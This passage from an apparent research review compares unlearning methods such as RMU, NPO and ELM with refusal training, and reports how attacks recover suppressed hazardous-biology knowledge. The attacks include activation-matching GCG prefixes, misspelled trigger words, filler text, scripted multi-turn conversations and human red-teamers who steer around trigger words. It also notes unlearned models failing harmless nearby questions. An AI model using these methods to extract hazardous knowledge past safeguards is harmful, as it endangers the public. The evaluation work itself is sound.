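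The comparison with image classifiers is also limited. A classifier always has other labels to give, so some altered image will nearly always fool it. An unlearned model might have lost the fact the attacker wants, and then no search would find it, even with good gradients. Gradient masking is a reason to distrust a failed attack on an unlearned model, but it doesn't show that a better attack would succeed.

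### An attack aimed at the noise

Łucki and colleagues' enhanced GCG, the search behind their optimised prefix, tries to stop the noise from starting. Because the string comes before the question, it can influence how the model processes the hazardous words. The original Zephyr first writes a continuation to the question. Its first ten tokens serve as a target, much as in ordinary GCG. For the next 25 tokens, $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the search compares the activations of the two models:

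$$\mathcal L_{\text{match}}=\frac{1}{n\,|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert h^{\,l}_\theta(t_i\mid a,x)-h^{\,l}_{\text{ref}}(t_i\mid a,x)\big\rVert^2$$

$L$ is the set of layers compared, $a$ is the prefix and $x$ is the question. The formula omits the earlier tokens of the continuation for brevity. Łucki and colleagues adapted this loss from an earlier attack, in which the reference model was given the question without the prefix. Giving both models the prefix worked much better, although the prefix can then shift both away from normal behaviour.

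They made further changes for RMU alone. They compared activations in the three layers that RMU training had altered, rescaling them so that each layer counted equally. They also compared activations over the question itself, since the noise can begin there, and gave the first matched tokens up to twice the weight of the last. They used prefixes of at least 100 tokens. For difficult prompts, they started from a prefix that had worked on an easier one.

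An adaptive attack like this one requires a theory of how the defence works and several design choices that follow from that theory. Someone repeating the experiment could easily leave out some of those choices.

### Conflicting results from the same attack

Łucki and colleagues' prefix raised the RMU model's biology accuracy to 53.9%, but *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports a much smaller gain from what it describes as the same attack. Its RMU model scored 28.0% without the attack and 30.9% with it, a difference hardly larger than chance variation. The paper also reports a score of 27.4%, but this is not comparable because the prefix was optimised on cybersecurity text and then tested on biology.

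The two papers used the same base model, Zephyr-7B, and their RMU models started with about the same accuracy. But Łucki and colleagues attacked the version that RMU's developers released, whereas the later paper used a newly trained one. Small differences in training could affect whether a prefix can steer the activations past a trigger.

The attacks may also have differed. The later paper describes a prefix optimised for 1,500 steps to make a target continuation more likely. Its description includes none of the changes that Łucki and colleagues made for RMU. If the re-run omitted those changes, its attack was closer to ordinary GCG, which both groups expect to fail.

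Format and selection could account for more of the gap. Chat markup alone could move a prefix's result by 20 points, so a prefix optimised in one format and tested in the other can seem to fail. Łucki and colleagues' prefixes for RMU also varied widely in accuracy, so their 53.9% is probably close to the best result of many searches, and a typical search would do worse.

The later paper's other results suggest that the search is erratic. It attacked two versions of several unlearned models. The second version was trained with random noise added to its activations on harmless text, so that a stray hazardous word in a harmless question does less damage. The NPO and DPO models also differ in whether they use the KL or MSE retain term to keep predictions on harmless text close to the original model's. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions in per cent, and recovered shares calculated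 from the paper's accuracies. The original model scored 64.5%.

| Training | No attack | With prefix | Recovered share | Recovered share, noise version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 30.9 | 8% | 36% |
| Adaptive RMU | 29.4 | 43.9 | 41% | 10% |
| NPO, KL | 28.8 | 32.2 | 10% | 58% |
| NPO, MSE | 27.0 | 52.9 | 69% | 5% |
| DPO, KL | 29.1 | 43.4 | 40% | 19% |
| DPO, MSE | 28.0 | 33.5 | 15% | 52% |

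These numbers probably don't describe stable properties of the models. Changing NPO's retain term raises the recovered share from 10% to 69%, and then adding noise during training lowers it to 5%. The same noise makes three of the six models look much weaker and the other three much stronger. Adaptive RMU differs from RMU mainly in scaling the target vector to the size of the original activations, so the argument about gradients applies equally to both, but the prefix recovered five times as much from Adaptive RMU.

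The models differed much less in the knowledge they had kept. When the same paper removed directions from the activations, the accuracy of these twelve models rose to between 51.7% and 64.8%, with plain RMU at 64.0%. The knowledge was evidently still there, but the search sometimes got stuck before reaching it.

If so, a low result from one search means little. Each search gives only a lower bound on $R(\theta)$, the most harmful output that any available prompt can draw out, so a search can show that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe. If a search gets stuck half the time, five independent searches will all get stuck only about 3% of the time, so the best of five would be far more informative than any single run. On this reasoning, 53.9% is still a sound finding about the released RMU model, but 30.9% is only weak evidence that another RMU model is safer.

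A third group's results are consistent with the 53.9% figure. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B with enhanced GCG and found that RMU and related methods were generally vulnerable.

The re-run also complicates the comparison with refusal, because both standard versions of DPO, which used "I don't know" replies as the preferred answers, lost more of their protection than RMU did. In Łucki and colleagues' main result, RMU lost more than DPO. The searches are so erratic that neither ordering deserves much confidence.

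### What the two scores miss

Even with a reliable attack, comparing the two safeguards requires a score that means the same thing for both. The table shows what WMDP accuracy and ASR record in four situations, assuming the researcher counts the most probable letter as the model's answer.

| What the attack produces | WMDP accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal, with the right letter ranked first | Correct | Failed attack |
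| Gibberish, with the right letter ranked first | Correct | Failed attack |
| A fluent, confident, wrong answer | Wrong | Successful attack |
| A fluent, correct answer | Correct | Successful attack |

For technical hazards, only a correct answer gives the attacker what they want. WMDP accuracy understates the protection from refusal training because it ignores refusals, which may be the only protection. ASR understates the protection from unlearning because it counts wrong answers as breaches, even though unlearning is supposed to produce them. ASR also overstates the protection from methods such as RMU when they produce gibberish but leave the knowledge intact, since a slightly better prompt might elicit a coherent answer. For requests that don't depend on facts, such as one for a hateful post, correctness hardly matters and ASR alone is a reasonable measure.

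Łucki and colleagues' 24 prefixes for RMU did not always restore fluency and accuracy together. They roughly gauged how natural the replies were by the text's perplexity under the original Zephyr, which averaged 70 without any prefix. Among prefixes that raised accuracy to at most about 40%, the more accurate ones also tended to produce more natural text, but this pattern did not hold at higher accuracy.

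The pattern partly depends on the format. Without the chat markup, perplexity fell as accuracy rose and then levelled off, so the prefixes that gave the highest accuracy produced text no less readable than those that gave middling accuracy. Łucki and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can reach low perplexity more easily by continuing a text than by replying helpfully. Perplexity is also a crude measure of readability. With no markup and no prefix, the RMU model's output already had an average perplexity of 19, though it was useless. In both formats, however, how natural the text sounded was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

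The attack that alters the spelling of trigger words shows the opposite mismatch. It brought the RMU model's letter accuracy almost level with that of the original, unprotected model. Łucki and colleagues also measured the RMU model's perplexity on the answers that the original model would have written, which is lower when a model is more likely to write them. The attack reduced this perplexity from about 2,370 to 31, but the original model's own figure was only about 1.5, so the RMU model was still much less likely to write those answers.

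Feng and colleagues found that the prefix raised the letter score but did not improve written answers, which is consistent with this. Low scores under this attack could therefore have two different explanations, because in the re-run with random perturbations the prefix did not raise even the letter score.

### When a wrong letter is not ignorance

A low WMDP score is usually the main evidence that unlearning has worked, but a model can also get a question wrong because one word in it triggers the protection. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* tested this by replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. The correct option didn't change and the new one was usually absurd, so the questions should have become slightly easier.

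The original Zephyr's accuracy changed little, from 58.4% to 59.8%. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 47.3%, one NPO model's from 55.8% to 29.4%, and one DPO model's from 53.5% to 24.9%, the level expected from guessing. These models had not forgotten the subjects in the exam, since they had answered the same questions much better earlier. Hazardous biology questions are full of the words that caused these drops, so some of the drop in WMDP accuracy must be a reaction to vocabulary, and letter scores cannot separate that reaction from lost knowledge.

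The DPO result also matters for the comparison with refusal. A user would notice a model that over-refuses by declining whenever it meets a suspicious word. When only the answer letter is scored, the same fault looks like a wrong answer, which on the WMDP questions looks like successful unlearning.

### Twelve methods under two scores

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* is the fullest attempt so far to compare the two kinds of score. Fan and colleagues used twelve methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B Instruct, and they sort these methods into three families. Gradient-ascent methods, such as NPO, push the model's predictions away from the original's. A second family, which includes RMU and circuit breaking, disrupts internal activations. The third family, which they call rejection-based, trains the model to decline and includes DPO, ELM and IDK+AP. IDK+AP trains the model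 to imitate "I don't know" replies to hazardous questions, with a second term to preserve normal answers to harmless ones. This third family is close to what others call refusal training, applied here to a single subject.

By their count, none of the twelve papers that introduced these methods had used written answers to check whether models forgot WMDP knowledge, and only five had tested any prompt attack.

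Fan and colleagues therefore added a written test. The model writes an answer, and a second model judges whether that answer implies the correct one. The score is the share of questions where it does. Each prompt begins with two worked examples of the expected format, a letter followed by the text of the option, to keep the answers within the four choices. The test therefore measures whether a model can write down the right option, which is much less demanding than writing usable instructions.

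When Fan and colleagues scored multiple-choice letters, rejection-based methods looked clearly worse than the others, which they think is one of the main reasons few researchers use these methods for unlearning. On written answers, the three methods differed much more from one another, and DPO did best. This would be expected if letter scoring misses the refusals that these methods were trained to give. A researcher who compared DPO with RMU on letters alone would tend to underrate DPO.

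The written test also showed a difference between NPO and RMU that the multiple-choice test had missed. When the models chose among four letters, NPO's got 28% of the hazardous questions right and RMU's got 27%. When they had to write an answer to one such question, NPO's model repeated a meaningless fragment, while RMU's wrote a loosely grammatical phrase unrelated to the question. Fan and colleagues looked at the raw scores that the models gave to each possible next token. NPO had pushed the scores for all four letters close to zero and made them nearly equal, while giving very high scores to meaningless tokens. RMU had kept the letters among the likely tokens but changed their order. So with NPO, the researcher is picking the highest-scoring of four letters that the model would never have written, and the resulting accuracy is a poor measure of what the model knows.

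NPO reduced the model's general ability in the process. Its MMLU score was 46%, against 60% for RMU, and it also did much worse than RMU on tests of following instructions and solving written arithmetic problems. DPO's results on those two tests stayed close to the original model's. Fan and colleagues combine letter and written scores, weigh forgetting against usefulness, and rank the activation-based methods first, the rejection-based methods second and the gradient-ascent methods last. The ranking depends on their choice to give the two kinds of score equal weight, and most of the results behind it are averages over quite different tests.

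The ranking of methods changed again under the enhanced GCG attack. The basic gradient-ascent methods generally resisted it better than the activation-based ones. Fan and colleagues suggest this may be because gradient ascent had damaged the model's ability to write anything. Among the rejection-based methods, ELM gave almost no protection, while IDK+AP kept nearly all of its protection but had also reduced the model's general ability much more than DPO had. Even within one family, then, the particular method mattered more than whether it taught the model to decline.

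Fan and colleagues measured resistance to this attack only by letter accuracy, although they had argued that letters can hide what a model writes. They didn't give the attacked models the written test. If all four letters rank far down the NPO model's list of likely next tokens, a prefix could reorder them without making the model more likely to write an answer. It could also fail to reorder them for reasons that have little to do with knowledge.

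Some of the twelve methods include extra training meant to make the unlearning harder to undo, and most of these resisted the attack better. The exception was RMU combined with latent adversarial training. Fan and colleagues compare this combination to adversarial logit pairing, a defence for image classifiers that turned out to protect only against small changes. They found that the combination's loss surface was irregular, while a more robust method's was smooth. Gradient searches have trouble following an irregular surface, so a weaker attack might well have made the combination look more robust than it is.

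### What a fair test needs

A fair test would attack each safeguard with methods suited to it. For a refusal-trained model, these include searching for a compliant opening, prefilling one, and disguising the request. For an RMU model, the attack should keep the activations close to the original model's, and NPO may need an attack that nobody has designed yet. Researchers should also run each attack against the other safeguard, since the spelling attack on RMU also helped against NPO and DPO. They should give both models the same number of searches and report the spread of results as well as the best one. To avoid rewarding luck, they should choose the best prefix on one set of questions and score it on another.

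Both scores have to come from the same replies. Suppose that 60% of the replies under attack are fluent and compliant, and that 54% of the answers are correct. If $P(C)$ is the first share and $P(K)$ the second, the share of replies that are both can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max\big(0,\ P(C)+P(K)-1\big)\ \le\ P(C\cap K)\ \le\ \min\big(P(C),\,P(K)\big)$$

which here runs from 14% to 54%. At one end of that range the safeguard mostly works, and at the other it has mostly failed. Publishing an ASR and a WMDP accuracy side by side cannot tell the two apart, especially if they come from different sets of questions. Someone has to check each reply for both willingness and correctness.

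Letter accuracy would still be useful alongside that joint score. If an attack restores the letters but not the writing, the knowledge can still be reached with a prompt, and the developer should expect a better attack to restore the writing too. For a refusal-trained model, the researchers would also need to measure letter accuracy before the attack, since refusal training may never have lowered it.

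The main comparisons are by Łucki and colleagues; Zhang, Yang and colleagues; and Fan and colleagues. None of these groups scored replies under attack for willingness and correctness together.

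## What prompts alone recover from unlearned models

A developer who hosts a model and keeps its weights private mainly needs to know what users can get out of it with prompts alone. Łucki and colleagues optimised a prefix that recovered 47% to 70% of the lost biology score, but they needed the weights to find it. Other researchers have tried a wider range of prompts on unlearned models, from automatic searches to people talking to the model for hours. Only two of these studies also tested attacks on refusal-trained models, and neither used the same questions for both kinds of model.

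### Five prompt attacks on eight unlearning methods

Che and colleagues ran the broadest automated test. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, which alter a model's activations or weights. The prompt attacks were GCG; AutoPrompt, an older gradient-guided search; BEAST, a search that uses the text's probability instead of gradients; a version of PAIR; and one hand-written preface. Each prompt attack had to produce a single piece of text that worked on any question, so it could not succeed by including hints about a particular answer.

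The table gives biology accuracy in per cent for the best version of each method. The recovered shares are calculated from these rounded accuracies, so they could be off by two or three percentage points. The last column gives the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, the test of conversation.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered by prompt | Recovered by tampering | MT-Bench |
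|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | – | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 18% | 70% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 18% | 84% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 30% | 102% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 5% | 91% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 2% | 88% | 7.1 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 3% | 85% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 4% | 93% | 1.3 |
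| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 2% | 19% | 1.2 |

RepNoise pushes the internal representation of harmful text towards random noise, PB&J uses projections of the activations to damage performance on the forget set, and gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term. Gradient difference and TAR left models whose output was often not fluent, so their resistance to prompts is weak evidence that the unlearning worked.

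For the other six methods, the knowledge was mostly still in the weights, but these prompts mostly failed to retrieve it. Circuit breaking is the clearest case, since tampering recovered 40 points and the best prompt only two. Even the gains for RMU and ELM may overstate what the prompts recovered. The best prompt also raised the score of the original model, which had nothing removed, by five points, so some of the gain probably came from making the task clearer.

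But the attacks were fairly weak. Che and colleagues ran GCG for only 10 to 50 gradient steps, compared with 2,500 in the early test on Yi-34B, and did not adapt it to the noise that RMU injects. The five attacks also tended to succeed and fail on the same models, so they provide much weaker evidence of robustness than five independent attacks would. Across 65 versions of the unlearned models, saved at different stages of training, the correlations between the attacks' results ranged from 0.78 to 0.97.

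The UK AI Security Institute added a private prompt attack that the people training the models had not seen. Che and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could give a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar prompt might recover. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five ordinary prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, but it matched or beat the institute's attack on only 60. Fine-tuning therefore gives a good but approximate upper limit on what prompt attacks can recover.

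### The refusal-tuned models in the same study

Che and colleagues ran the same eleven types of attack on nine other versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight had some form of refusal or jailbreak-resistance training, including the original model, a circuit-broken one and one trained with latent adversarial training. The ninth was an uncensored model that its developer had tuned to comply with everything. All eight safety-tuned models were vulnerable, most of all to fine-tuning and to Cascade, a private multi-turn prompt attack from Haize Labs. Fine-tuning did at least as well on these models as the best of the five ordinary prompt attacks, much as it had on the unlearned models.

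The prompt-attack results for unlearned and refusal-tuned models are on different scales. The unlearned models are measured by WMDP accuracy, on which an attack can recover about 45 points, the gap between guessing and the original model's 70%. Che and colleagues scored the refusal-tuned models with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader of how far a reply complies with a harmful request, on which a model that always refuses scores zero. A ten-point rise in WMDP accuracy is more than a fifth of what the model lost, while a ten-point rise on StrongREJECT is a modest increase in compliance across requests that mostly have nothing to do with biology.

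Measuring biology accuracy in both groups would not help either, because general refusal training probably leaves it almost unchanged.

The private attacks also differed between the two groups. Cascade, which holds a conversation with the model, was one of the most effective attacks on the refusal-tuned models, and the tampering attacks generally did no better. Che and colleagues did not run Cascade on the unlearned models and used the institute's attack instead. An unlearned model that withstood five single-turn prompts might have done much worse against a persistent conversation.

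### Rephrased questions

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* tested RMU and LLMU with prompts that need no search. It translated hazardous questions, rewrote them as poems or conversations, replaced their technical terms, or put irrelevant text or five worked examples before them. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a term that keeps predictions on harmless text close to the original model's. The study did not include a refusal-trained model for comparison.

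It reports that simple prompts raised accuracy more than tenfold. In one case, a Llama model treated with LLMU, accuracy on cybersecurity questions rose by 1,750%, from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing. The starting scores are so low because the models had to write an answer, and unanswered questions counted as wrong. The researchers also kept adjusting the training until a model scored below 20%, so the models they trained themselves were bound to leave many questions unanswered.

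The paper gives enough detail to separate answering more often from answering better. Let $A$ be the overall accuracy and $p$ the accuracy on the questions that the model did answer. The share it answered is then $A/p$. If it had guessed on all the others, its accuracy would have been

$$A' = A + \frac14\left(1-\frac{A}{p}\right)$$

The table applies this to the biology results, using the prompt that gave the highest overall accuracy in each case. All figures are percentages.

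| Model | Reported, before | Reported, best prompt | With guesses, before | With guesses, best prompt | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 18.5 | 25.4 | 36.8 | 31.3 | 66.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 14.6 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 31.5 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 3.0 | 37.4 | 26.7 | 43.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 10.8 | 21.3 | 26.7 | 28.8 | 71.0 |

Accuracy appeared to double for both models treated with RMU, but nearly all of the gain came from answering more questions. For Llama with LLMU, however, translation recovered roughly 37% of the lost accuracy. It raised the share of questions the model answered from 5% to 77%, and the model got about half of those right. For Zephyr with LLMU, the prompt lowered the corrected score from 36.8% to 31.3%. Without the prompt, the model answered only about a quarter of the questions but got 69% of those right, about the same as the original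 model. Either it still had most of the knowledge or it had answered only the easier questions.

This correction probably also explains why Che and colleagues left translation out of their main tests. They had tried both translation and prompts with very many worked examples, but these consistently failed. They scored the answer letter the model preferred, whether or not it would have written one, so a prompt could not raise the score just by getting the model to answer.

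### Filler text and ELM

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests across three model families, using the same eight unlearning methods as Che and colleagues. They scored both the letter the model wrote and the letter to which it gave the highest probability, and counted unusable written answers as 25%, the score expected from guessing. They did not test a refusal-trained model either.

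The original Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the biology questions correctly. With this scoring, RMU and ELM both brought the figure down to about 30%, but only about 40% of the RMU model's answers were in a usable form, compared with 90% of the ELM model's. When Jang and colleagues put filler text in front of the question, ELM's accuracy rose to 57.3%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. The text contained no biology and no instructions to comply, and finding it required no search.

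They then trained linear probes on the models' activations. The probes could read the right answers from the ELM model much better with the filler text than without it. ELM had evidently left the knowledge in place and suppressed it only in certain contexts. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the model splits the filler text into tokens might disrupt the suppression, but they did not test this.

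No other method showed a comparable gain. Models trained with RMU, circuit breaking and PB&J resisted every rephrasing and kept most of their general ability. Those trained with TAR, gradient difference, RepNoise and RMU with latent adversarial training also resisted, but had lost more general ability, which Jang and colleagues think may partly explain their resistance. Jang and colleagues describe RMU as robust knowledge removal, but their evidence does not establish that. Łucki and colleagues restored all of RMU's lost biology score by deleting directions from the model's activations, so the rephrasing tests show at most that these prompts did not get past the noise.

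A smaller study is consistent with this. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried four styles of jailbreak prompt, including role-play and obfuscation, on cybersecurity questions. The prompts recovered less from a model unlearned with RMU than from one whose activations were steered at run time without changing its weights. They recovered slightly less still when the model was unlearned with the paper's own method, which is closely related to RMU. The study did not compare these methods with refusal training.

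### Scripted conversations

In August 2026, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* introduced WMDP++, which adds a worst-case score and a set of boundary questions to the original benchmark. The worst-case score is the highest accuracy that any of three attacks achieves. The boundary questions are harmless but close in subject to the hazardous ones.

Enhanced GCG, the search that produces the optimised prefix, is the only one of the three attacks that needs the model's weights. Dialogue Injection Attack (DIA) shows the model a made-up earlier conversation in which it has already agreed to cooperate. Crescendo starts with innocuous questions and works up to the hazardous one over several turns. The paper tests five unlearning methods and no refusal-trained model. SimNPO is a version of NPO without the frozen reference copy, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting step that would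 interfere with the retain set. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its first four columns cover hazardous biology.

| Model | Method | Direct question | Enhanced GCG | DIA | Crescendo | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 69.1 | – | – | – | 60.1 | 100 |
| | RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 40.2 | 26 |
| | ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 25.0 | 53.9 | 48 |
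| | NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 49.0 | 36 |
| | SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 37.1 | 29 |
| | OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 53.8 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 65.9 | – | – | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| | RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 57.6 | 47 |
| | ELM | 26.6 | 49.3 | 45.8 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 28 |
| | NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 27.2 | 24.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| | SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 27.8 | 33.5 | 47.4 | 67 |
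| | OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 52.7 | 36 |

Llama-3-8B models unlearned with RMU and SimNPO score almost the same when asked the questions directly, but enhanced GCG, the most effective attack on both, raises their scores to 28% and 60% respectively. It recovered 7% of what RMU had removed and 79% of what SimNPO had removed. The two scripted conversations, which an ordinary user could attempt, left every Llama model close to 25%.

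That last result is less reassuring than it looks. SimNPO scored exactly 24.67% under both conversations and OrthoGrad 24.74%, and the two scores differ by only one question in 1,273. Several models also got one of these two scores when worked examples came before the question. This pattern would be expected if a model chose the same letter for nearly every question. In that case the longer prompts had disrupted its choice among the letters, and its score is weak evidence of what it knows or might have written in a real conversation.

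The worst-case score also leaves out direct questions, which can make unlearning look more effective than it was. Zephyr with SimNPO answered 45.6% of the direct questions correctly, but every attack lowered its accuracy, so its "worst case" was only 41.4%. A sensible worst-case measure would count the direct question as one of the attacks.

WMDP++ attacked the same released Zephyr RMU model as Łucki and colleagues, using their published code, and reached 36.4%, compared with 53.9% in the original attack. This is further evidence that the search is erratic, so RMU's low figures in this table are not firm upper limits.

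The black-box evidence is strongest for ELM on Zephyr. Crescendo raised its accuracy to 54.1%, higher than enhanced GCG reached with full access to the weights. Worked examples from ordinary school and college biology raised it to 55.8%, close to the 57.3% that Jang and colleagues got with filler text. These three quite different black-box prompts each recovered between 70% and 75% of the lost score. On Llama-3-8B, the same biology examples raised ELM's accuracy only from 33% to 39%, so the weakness depends on the base model or on how ELM's training went.

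The researchers had also planned to include PAIR, but its attacker model kept helping the target. At first its prompts sometimes contained the answer, and after the researchers fixed that, the prompts still contained hints. An attack that supplies part of the knowledge can't test whether the target still has it. This problem hardly arises with refusal-trained models, where the attack only has to get the model to comply.

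### Whether RMU is robust or merely damaged

RMU had the lowest worst-case score on both base models in WMDP++, but it also did a lot of damage to other knowledge. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy on the boundary questions fell from 100% to 26%, about what guessing gives. MMLU fell by 20 points, and accuracy on school and college biology fell from 75% to 38%. Losing this much general biology would itself make hazardous biology harder to extract.

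Damage cannot fully explain the resistance to prompts. SimNPO damaged the same base model about as badly, leaving it at 37% on MMLU and 29% on the boundary questions, but the attack still raised its accuracy on hazardous questions to 60%. The released Zephyr version of RMU lost only one point on MMLU and three on school and college biology, and it scored at most 36% on hazardous questions under attack. The RMU model that Che and colleagues trained from Llama-3-8B lost five points on MMLU, and the best prompt got 34%. So RMU can resist these prompts without making a model generally incapable, and the WMDP++ version for Llama seems to have been unusually destructive.

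Even the released Zephyr model's accuracy on the boundary questions fell from 98% to 47%. MMLU scores barely reflect this drop because few MMLU questions are near the forgotten subject. RMU's noise appears to extend to harmless biology related to that subject. The same noise that makes the model less useful there probably also contributes to its robustness, because an attacker who approaches a hazardous question through related harmless ones encounters it too.

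There are only 100 boundary questions per subject, so a score of 26% is uncertain by about nine points either way. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, and a human expert checked the cybersecurity ones but not the biology ones. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* calls them expert-level, but small models that got about two-thirds of the hazardous questions right scored 98% to 100% on the boundary questions, so the right option may be easy to spot. If so, RMU's fall to 26% is more striking, because the model failed questions that needed little expertise.

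A model can also score low on the boundary questions and still have the harmless knowledge. Zephyr with ELM scored 28% when asked directly and 93% after a few worked examples of the same kind. RMU's score fell to 25% with worked examples, but they are a poor test of a model that reacts to biological vocabulary, because they add more of it.

### Human red-teamers

A determined person can notice how the model reacts and change approach, which none of these automatic attacks can do. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses, through Scale AI. The red-teamers worked through a chat interface, much like ordinary users of a hosted model. They could not see the model's internals or probabilities, or write the beginning of its reply.

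For the unlearning test, Li, Han and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrote 43 of the WMDP biology questions as open-ended questions, and graded the results by hand. Human red-teamers succeeded on 51.2% of the questions. Six automatic attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, each succeeded on at most 11.6%, and at least one of the six succeeded on 25.6%.

With 43 questions, the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 67%. The chart of results also has no bar for the unprotected model, so there is no way to calculate what share of its ability the red-teamers recovered. If that model could have answered 70% of the open questions, its accuracy on the multiple-choice version in Che and colleagues' tests, the red-teamers would have recovered nearly three-quarters of its ability. Open questions are usually harder, so its true rate may have been lower and the recovered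 share higher.

This is the strongest evidence that prompts alone can defeat RMU. The red-teamers needed no access to the weights, and the model had to produce an answer, not just rank four multiple-choice letters. Their comments fit what Łucki and colleagues found inside the model. Several noticed that particular words triggered the gibberish, and they had most success with tactics that kept those words out of the conversation. Fictional framing, which usually works well on other models, did poorly. Six in seven successful attacks took more than one turn.

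The red-teamers also found RMU hard to break. One called it "definitely the most challenging I've seen so far", and another generally could not discuss topics even remotely close to the target with it. This is consistent with the low boundary scores, and it suggests that a biology student with harmless questions would also struggle to get useful answers from the model.

### Why the human figures do not compare RMU with refusal

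Li, Han and colleagues also had red-teamers attack four defences meant to stop a model from complying with harmful requests, all built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DeRTa is the closest of the four to ordinary refusal training, and trains a model to break off and refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. Cygnet is a commercial system based on circuit breaking. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 240 HarmBench requests.

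| Defence | Human red-teamers | Six automatic attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 51.7 | 8.3 |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4 | 10.0 |
| DeRTa | 87.9 | 68.3 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | not tested |

RMU's 51.2% and DeRTa's 87.9% do not show that unlearning resists prompt attacks much better than refusal training. Li, Han and colleagues say explicitly, and with good reason, that readers should not compare the two sets of human results.

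To answer the questions used for RMU, the model had to get specific technical facts right. HarmBench, however, includes misinformation, harassment and petty crime as well as chemistry and biology, and a model can satisfy many of its requests just by being willing to write.

The red-teamers also had far more time with RMU. On HarmBench, at most three people attempted each request, and each had up to 30 minutes. Thirty minutes proved too short for the biology questions, so the researchers removed the time limit, let people choose which questions to attack, and stopped after 240 hours in total. That averages more than five and a half hours per question, compared with at most an hour and a half on HarmBench. The extra time should have made RMU look weaker than it would have under the HarmBench rules.

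The red-teamers' lack of technical background in biosecurity has the opposite effect. Such a background matters little for getting a model to write a scam email, but a great deal for steering a conversation towards a fact about a virus and recognising that fact when it appears. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that specialists might have done better against RMU.

The grading also differed. On HarmBench, an attack counted as successful only if human reviewers and GPT-4o both accepted the reply as harmful, and GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the replies that the reviewers had accepted. The researchers graded the biology answers entirely by hand, because the HarmBench instructions could not be used to distinguish correct technical answers from incorrect ones.

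These differences do not all shift the results in the same direction, and nobody has measured how large any of them is. Even the near tie between RMU and circuit breaking, at 51.2% and 51.7%, could be a coincidence. None of these studies made a direct comparison with refusal training, which would require the same red-teamers to put the 43 biology questions to a Llama-3-8B model trained to refuse them, with the same time and graders.

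## Whether the advantage survives a stronger refusal baseline

Unlearning looked best in the experiments by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, whose refusal training used only 100 harmful questions and no jailbreak prompts. A developer who relied on refusals would use far more examples and add the jailbreaks it knew about. Later studies have tried both, and unlearning still does better than refusal training in some of their comparisons and worse in others, often depending on the unlearning method.

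### Forty thousand examples for each method

In April 2026, *Exclusive Unlearning* compared unlearning with refusal training, using equal amounts of data. It started from four small chat models that already refused most plain harmful requests: Llama-3.2 with one and three billion weights, and OLMo-2 with one and seven billion. One copy of each model was trained to refuse through DPO on 40,000 pairs of answers. Another was trained to unlearn 40,000 harmful answers through gradient ascent. Both copies also trained on ordinary medical questions, because the study was about models built for a single field. A second set of experiments used mathematics instead of medicine.

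The researchers took two public sets of harmful questions, one of 100 and one of 217, and combined every question with the same 20 jailbreak prompts, none of which had appeared in training. The ShieldLM classifier judged the replies. On the plain questions, attack success was 0% for every model unlearned with gradient ascent and at most 2.8% for the medical models trained with DPO. On the jailbroken questions, attacks succeeded less often after DPO than after unlearning in all four medical models. For Llama-3.2-3B, the success rates on the two sets were 3.5% and 2.5% after DPO, and 25.5% and 23.3% after unlearning.

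The table gives attack success in per cent on the first jailbroken set. Eraser here means gradient ascent with random text around each harmful question. SKU trains a copy of the model to be harmful, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The last column shows the study's own method.

| Kept field | Model | Original | Field training only | DPO | Gradient ascent | Eraser | SKU | Exclusive Unlearning |
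|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5 | 48.6 | 6.7 | 21.0 | 17.2 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
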